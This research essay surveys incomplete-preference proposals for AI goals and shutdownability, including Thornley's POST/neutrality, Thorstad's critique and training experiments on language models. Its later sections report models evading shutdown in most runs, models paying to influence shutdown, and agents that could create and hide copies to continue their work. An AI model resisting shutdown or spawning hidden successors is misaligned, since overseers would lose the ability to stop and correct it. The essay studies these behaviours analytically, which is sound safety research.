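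People usually want the first robot because the room may not be sealed after all. The owner can account for this by giving some probability to an environment in which people get in. The history in which someone steps in front of the robot is then attainable, so an optimal policy must be best after that history, however unlikely it is. This answers the objection for an owner who cares about accidents, but not for someone who wants the robot to have a safe disposition for its own sake, even when it is certain that nobody will ever get in. That person needs a ranking of policies, which is difficult to carry over to other environments.

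Another objection, a practical one, is that nobody has considered preferences about most histories, let alone about lotteries over them. With two observations and two actions, there are over a million histories of ten steps. Marklund and Van Roy accept this objection for endless runs, which is why the people in their model compare short clips. A designer then infers the relation from a few comparisons and general principles. In a related point about experiments in which people choose irrationally, Bowling and colleagues distinguish how people behave when they pursue a goal from whether the goal itself can be stated coherently.

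Another objection is that a single ranking can't capture goals whose parts can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* observes that accepting the reward hypothesis means encoding only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. This objection applies to totality and the other conditions for a reward, but not to relations on lotteries in general, since a preorder can leave any number of lotteries unranked. However, a designer who gives up totality can no longer rely on backward induction to find a best action at every step.

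## Goals left incomplete on purpose

A designer who states a goal as a preorder that leaves some options incomparable asks the agent only to avoid any option that is strictly worse than another available one. The designer gives no instruction for choosing between incomparable options. For example, suppose one policy for a delivery robot is at least as good as another when its average scores for speed and safety are both at least as high. Two policies are then incomparable if one scores higher on speed and the other scores higher on safety.

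| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 9 | 4 |
| Footpath | 5 | 8 |
| Detour | 4 | 7 |

The footpath beats the detour on both aims, so the robot should never take the detour. The road and the footpath are both maximal, but neither is at least as good as the other, so no policy is optimal. The robot will still take one of them, and which one depends on something outside the stated goal. If its program checks the policies in order and switches only to a strictly better one, the choice depends on the order of the list. If an engineer combines the two scores into one reward, it depends on the weights, and the robot takes the road whenever the weight on speed is above one half.

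A robot can take a maximal action at every step and still follow a policy that is worse than another available one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot works in the morning or the evening. In the morning it can score (4, 0) or (0, 1), and in the evening (1, 0) or (0, 4). At either time, neither option is better than the other. But a robot that picks (0, 1) in the morning and (1, 0) in the evening averages (0.5, 0.5), while one that picks (4, 0) and (0, 4) averages (2, 2). The designer therefore has to compare whole policies. Any policy with the highest sum of the two averages is maximal.

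### Learning from "neither"

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of trajectories (records of an agent's states and actions), and a program infers a reward from the answers. Designers commonly discard a pair if the person can't decide. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) keeps such pairs and adds a fourth label, "incomparable", to "first better", "second better" and "equivalent".

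They assume that the person has a separate utility for each aim, and that the designer knows how many aims there are. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's advantage on each of two aims. Each label gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

α and β describe how readily the person uses the last two labels, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict between the aims. The next table uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

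| Advantages (δ₁, δ₂) | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (8, −1) | 55% | 0% | 5% | 40% |

The first three rows meet the requirements set by Drago and colleagues. In the last row the aims conflict, yet "first better" is the most likely label. Their requirement for conflicts covers only advantages and disadvantages of equal size, so in the model a large gain on one aim can outweigh a small loss on the other. This may match how people answer, but it differs from the relation in which one trajectory must be at least as good on every aim.

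They prove that no model meeting their requirements gives a convex fitting problem when there are two or more aims, so a standard fitting method may stop at parameters that aren't the best. If the fit finds the best parameters, their bound on the error in the label probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. Otherwise the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a procedure that avoids this for two aims, but not for three. The bounds also assume each utility is a linear function of known features.

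Even knowing the label probabilities exactly wouldn't always reveal the aims. With two aims, the probabilities determine everything except which aim is which and how strongly they conflict, since doubling the conflict and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. With three or more, infinitely many sets of aims can fit equally well. The policy that is best under equal weights can always be recovered. With two aims, every policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned utilities also maximises some weighted sum of the true utilities, though the method may miss some maximal policies. With three, policies found far from equal weights are only approximately maximal, and with more than three, even that isn't guaranteed. The designer still has to choose among the remaining policies.

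### Whose preferences are incomplete

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe agents must be able to handle uncertainty and incomplete preferences. In their model, an assistant learns a person's utility from her stated preferences, then acts, defers to her or does nothing. If she is fully rational, the assistant always stays under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it does so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility.

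Gaps in a person's preferences matter because, when she has to choose between incomparable answers, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes her preferences are total will treat the reversal as a mistake, which can weaken its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the assistant shouldn't make this assumption.

This is a good reason to let people answer "neither", but it doesn't show that safety requires gaps. People also reverse their choices through inattention, and an assistant could defer just because it is unsure of a total ranking. The gaps are also in the person's preferences, and an assistant could record them accurately while having total preferences of its own, such as always preferring to ask her when she has a gap.

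Their treatment of shutdown gives the instruction to shut down strict priority over the task, like the earlier tie-breaking agent, and doesn't rely on gaps either. Such a ranking can be total, but it has no break-even point. Whether strict priority is necessary depends on how much risk of disobedience is acceptable. If the task is worth between 0 and 1, a penalty of 2 for disobeying is enough to deter certain disobedience. With that penalty, the agent would still accept an extra 1% risk of disobeying for any gain on the task above 0.02, whereas under strict priority it would accept no extra risk.

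### The shutdown theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the agent's own preferences. His 2024 theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
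- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a larger chance of a lottery it prefers.
- Moving probability between equivalent parts of a lottery gives an equivalent lottery.
- It predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Let U be the lottery the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the one it expects if somebody does. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The chance of U is then 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. So the agent tries to prevent a press if U ≻ P and tries to cause one if P ≻ U.

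The six assumptions don't include totality, but totality affects how often the agent will have a preference between U and P. If its preferences are total and it prefers neither, then U ∼ P, and even the slightest improvement to U gives it a reason to interfere. A useful agent must notice small differences, so it will rarely find U and P exactly equivalent.

Thorstad objects that the theorem omits the request to shut down. His dog would rather keep something it has picked up, but drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent that hears a request may conclude that carrying on is dangerous and so prefer P. Or it may care about respecting the request, which contradicts the sixth assumption. The theorem therefore gives reason for alarm only if the agent is badly mistaken about human wishes or largely indifferent to them.

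A defender can reply that a safeguard is meant for exactly this kind of agent. Thorstad answers that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The evidence he reviews is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But in a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Neither experiment involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about the case that worries Thornley.

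### No preference between lengths

*The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier post by Thornley, looks for preferences that keep an agent useful and still allow people to shut it down. He proposes dropping totality. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls the proposed condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such preferences can form a preorder with a separate ranking for each length.

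Trajectories of different lengths have to be incomparable rather than equivalent. If an agent that wants paperclips considered a short trajectory with five paperclips equivalent to a long one with five, adding a sixth to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown. POST requires the agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them is improved. People's preferential gaps are usually narrower, so a large enough change to one option creates a preference. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, with or without chocolate chips in the mint, but he would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins.

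Thornley argues, much as Petersen does, that an agent with this gap can escape the earlier trading argument by making a plan and keeping to it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen also proves that, for agents that meet unforeseen options, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Few actions determine exactly when an agent will shut down. By "no preference", Thornley means that the agent chooses at random, so an agent would sometimes resist shutdown if it believed that resisting and allowing shutdown each led to a definite, different trajectory length. He argues that a competent agent won't believe this. For every action, it should give each possible length some probability, because no evidence could change its mind about a length it had given zero probability. It therefore chooses between lotteries that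 cover the same lengths, and POST doesn't specify preferences between those.

Two further conditions fill this gap. The first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. Under the second, which concerns costly shifts, an agent with no preference among a lottery's possible results won't accept a worse version of any of them merely to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference among five ice cream flavours won't pay a dollar to bias a wheel that picks one.

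Together these conditions imply *Neutrality*, which means that the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one, even if the two options give the lengths different probabilities. Thornley's example is an agent that can give up a paperclip to make a longer life more likely.

| Action | Shut down after 1 step | Shut down after 2 steps | Average paperclips |
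|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (chance 0.9) | 3 paperclips (chance 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (chance 0.1) | 2 paperclips (chance 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because it then gets one more paperclip at either length. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists if it chooses only maximal options and if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better at one length and no worse at any other. The proof doesn't apply if the agent loses nothing by resisting.

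He also derives a stronger condition, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Its preferences between the lotteries it faces in use are then complete, even though its preferences between trajectories are incomplete.

But neutrality conflicts with independence. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries of a single length by their average number of paperclips. Let N be a lottery with a 50% chance of ten paperclips and shutdown after one step, and a 50% chance of no paperclips and shutdown after two steps. The table gives the average at each length before and after mixing.

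| Lottery | Average if shut down after 1 step | Average if shut down after 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 |
| Even mixture of Allow and N | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of Resist and N | 8.3 | 1.3 |

Allow is better than Resist at both lengths, but mixing each with N reverses the preference at both lengths. Resist seldom leads to shutdown after one step, so if shutdown occurs then in its mixture, the outcome probably comes from N, which yields ten paperclips. This reversal violates even one-way independence.

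If a coin toss decides between N and the choice about shutdown, a neutral agent planning before the toss prefers to resist. If the toss then gives it the choice, it prefers to allow shutdown. Thornley's proof still holds, because before the toss resisting isn't costly at either length. But the example is a problem for his reply to the trading argument, since an agent that plans before the toss and keeps to its plan will resist. N is contrived, and an agent that decides afresh after the toss avoids the problem, but it then needs some other protection against bad trades.

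### Results from training

To train an agent towards POST, designers can run it repeatedly in environments it can't tell apart and reduce its reward whenever it repeats a length it has already chosen. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by randomising over lengths and then performing as well as it can at the length it picks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. report that simple agents learned to do both in small grid environments.

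In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that collect coins on a grid and to language models. They reran the language-model experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. The revised paper, dated 7 October 2026, covers four models. A typical training prompt offers shutdown after 50,000 steps with work scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with work scoring 9 or 7. The model should choose at random between the options scoring 5 and 9. This target stays the same when the scores change, so a model that merely ranked two particular trajectories as equivalent would not meet it.

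A second test measures whether the model will accept a lower score at each length to make later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, accepting this trade raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, but lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late. A neutral model would decline. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (before the arrow) with the new method (after it). Randomness is measured as entropy, which would be about 0.90 on this test for a model that always chose evenly.

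| Model | Randomness over lengths | Pays to influence shutdown | Pays when the expected gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The models learned to randomise over lengths while still choosing the better work at each length almost every time. This carried over only weakly to lotteries, since they still accepted a loss to influence shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers on the main test. An agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never do this, so the trained models must fail at least one of them. Added noise doesn't explain the whole improvement, because two models fell below 50% when the gain was small, which more random choices wouldn't produce, and all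 four still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved their score at some length and lowered it at none. But these were written answers about imagined tasks, and no model had a real chance to resist shutdown.

In the coin-collecting task, the new method raised randomness from 0 to about 0.75 on unseen grids. It also raised the share of available coin value that agents collected, given the length they chose, from 0.64–0.67 to 0.74. The researchers suggest that randomising kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

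### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main objection to the proposal is that longer trajectories are often better for the user. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins, but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, but an agent trained to randomise over trajectory lengths often doesn't, however many coins the extra steps would bring. He compares its reasoning to that of a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

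Thornley anticipates this comparison and discusses a similar case about paying someone to protect a parked car. Refusing to pay is a mistake because the owner prefers paying and keeping the windscreen intact to saving the money and having it smashed. The agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This reply shows that the agent is not irrational, but the loss Thorstad describes falls on the user, who does have that preference.

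Thornley could add that in actual use the agent chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, so it wouldn't randomise as it does on the grid. It would still refuse to give anything up for more time. In the test prompt above, that refusal lowers its expected score by 0.4 points, and the loss could be much larger if a task needed a long run. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length the agent chooses, which leaves this loss out. They plan to test how well neutral agents perform when length counts.

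Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents to carry on its work. A comment published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that an agent would do this if it helped enough at each trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that people would probably notice them because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them merely to avoid an earlier shutdown. This is less reassuring if the agent can hide them without sacrificing anything.
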